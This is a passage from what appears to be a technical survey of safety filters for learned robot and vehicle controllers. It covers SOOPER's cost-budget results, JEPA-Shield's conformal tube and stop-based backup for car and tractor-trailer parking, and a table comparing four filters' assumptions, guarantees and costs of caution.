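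SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks, starting from prior policies that had learned under the wrong physics. The reported costs are averages over batches of 128 trajectories, which matches the guarantee but can hide individual bad runs. SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the average cost stayed within the budget, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the prior one.

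### A tube around the predicted motion

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest backup of the four, which is to stop. It comes from a different group than the hot-plate experiment. The task is to park a car or a tractor-trailer using overhead camera images. A tractor-trailer can also jackknife, meaning the trailer folds against the tractor.

The system starts from a world model that predicts latents without reconstructing images. One added network turns the predicted latents into positions and headings, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The limit therefore applies to physical distances and angles instead of to a learned danger score.

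Kim and colleagues set the margin using 1,000 held-out trajectories and $\alpha=0.05$. They used the weighted maximum described earlier, dividing each error in position or heading by the largest training error at the same horizon. The resulting margins form a tube around the predicted motion. If the largest training error was 0.1 metres after one step and 0.8 metres after the last, a conformal quantile of 0.9 gives a margin that widens from 0.09 to 0.72 metres.

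Each planning cycle then proceeds as follows.

1. The planner samples several hundred candidate action sequences, made of blocks that last 0.2 seconds each.
2. For each candidate, the shield tests the first block followed by stopping, then the first two blocks followed by stopping, and so on. A test passes if every position in the tube is clear of obstacles and, for the trailer, of jackknifing.
3. At the first failed test, the shield keeps the last version that passed. If the ninth block fails, the candidate becomes eight blocks and a stop.
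4. The planner averages the shielded candidates, giving more weight to better ones, and samples again around the average.
5. After the last round, the shield screens the final average too. The vehicle executes one block, takes a new image and plans again.

The last screening is necessary because an average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one candidate plan passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may lead into the obstacle.

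Kim and colleagues tested each version in 96 scenarios per task. The third task was parking a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. The table shows the share of successful runs.

| Version | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
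| Penalty for a low predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

On tractor-trailer parking, the shield reduced unsafe runs from 34.4% to 0% and raised success from 60.4% to 82.3%. A run that ends in a jackknife cannot succeed, so preventing jackknifes can improve performance as well as safety. But runs that were safe and did not finish in the right place rose from 5.2% (5 of 96) to 17.7% (17 of 96). Without the tube, some runs on the first two tasks became unsafe again.

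The complete system had no violations in its 288 runs. At 95% confidence, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1% across the three tasks combined, or about 3% for the tractor-trailer alone.

The theorem's 95% guarantee applies only to a single plan carried out without replanning, and only at the end of each block. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle moves 0.3 metres between these checkpoints. In the experiments, however, the vehicle replanned after every block. One successful manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or 127 blocks, and adding up a 5% risk for each plan gives no useful bound for the whole manoeuvre.

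Kim and colleagues also point out that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all the candidates the planner examines. For the tractor-trailer, the planner examines 640 candidates in each of six rounds. The calibration trajectories came from recorded driving, not from the planner's candidates, so the selection effect discussed earlier can make the tube too narrow. The tube also covers only errors in the predicted motion. If the second network fails to mark an obstacle, or the obstacle moves, the shield tests the plan against the wrong scene.

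Like the other filters, this one needs a safe start, so the vehicle must have a valid stopping plan before the first cycle. If that plan does not pass, the algorithm returns a failure. A stopping plan that passed in one cycle can also fail in the next if the new image gives a different estimate of the obstacles.

### What the four filters assume, guarantee and cost

| Filter | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | Measured cost of caution |
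|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Safe, familiar start; disagreement reveals unfamiliar hazards | Few false alarms on familiar data | 38% of actions replaced, against 7% without the disagreement term |
| ACoFi | The learned danger value follows real danger | Long-run rate of errors in that value | 46% of steps under the backup at $\alpha=0.1$; goals fell from 5.9 to 0.8 |
| SOOPER | A prior policy that is safe from the start; correct uncertainty bounds | Expected cost within the budget in every episode | The prior policy controls the rest of the episode after one refusal |
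| JEPA-Shield | Valid first stopping plan; final plan exchangeable with calibration; obstacles marked correctly | One plan, without replanning, at block ends | Safe but unsuccessful runs rose from 5% to 18% |

The losses in performance come from different tasks and were measured in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that the number of refusals alone is a poor measure of the loss. UNISafe replaced many actions and still completed more tasks than the unfiltered robot, whereas the car with ACoFi completed far fewer. The loss depends on whether the backup policy leaves the robot able to continue its task. A poor latent representation increases the loss, as it did for the filters in the maze.

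SOOPER has the strongest safety guarantee of the four but also assumes the most, because someone must supply a policy that is already safe. JEPA-Shield's backup, which stops the vehicle, is easier to trust than a learned one, but it suits a slow vehicle among parked cars. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident. For such systems, an engineer has to establish that the backup works before arguing that the filter keeps the system safe.
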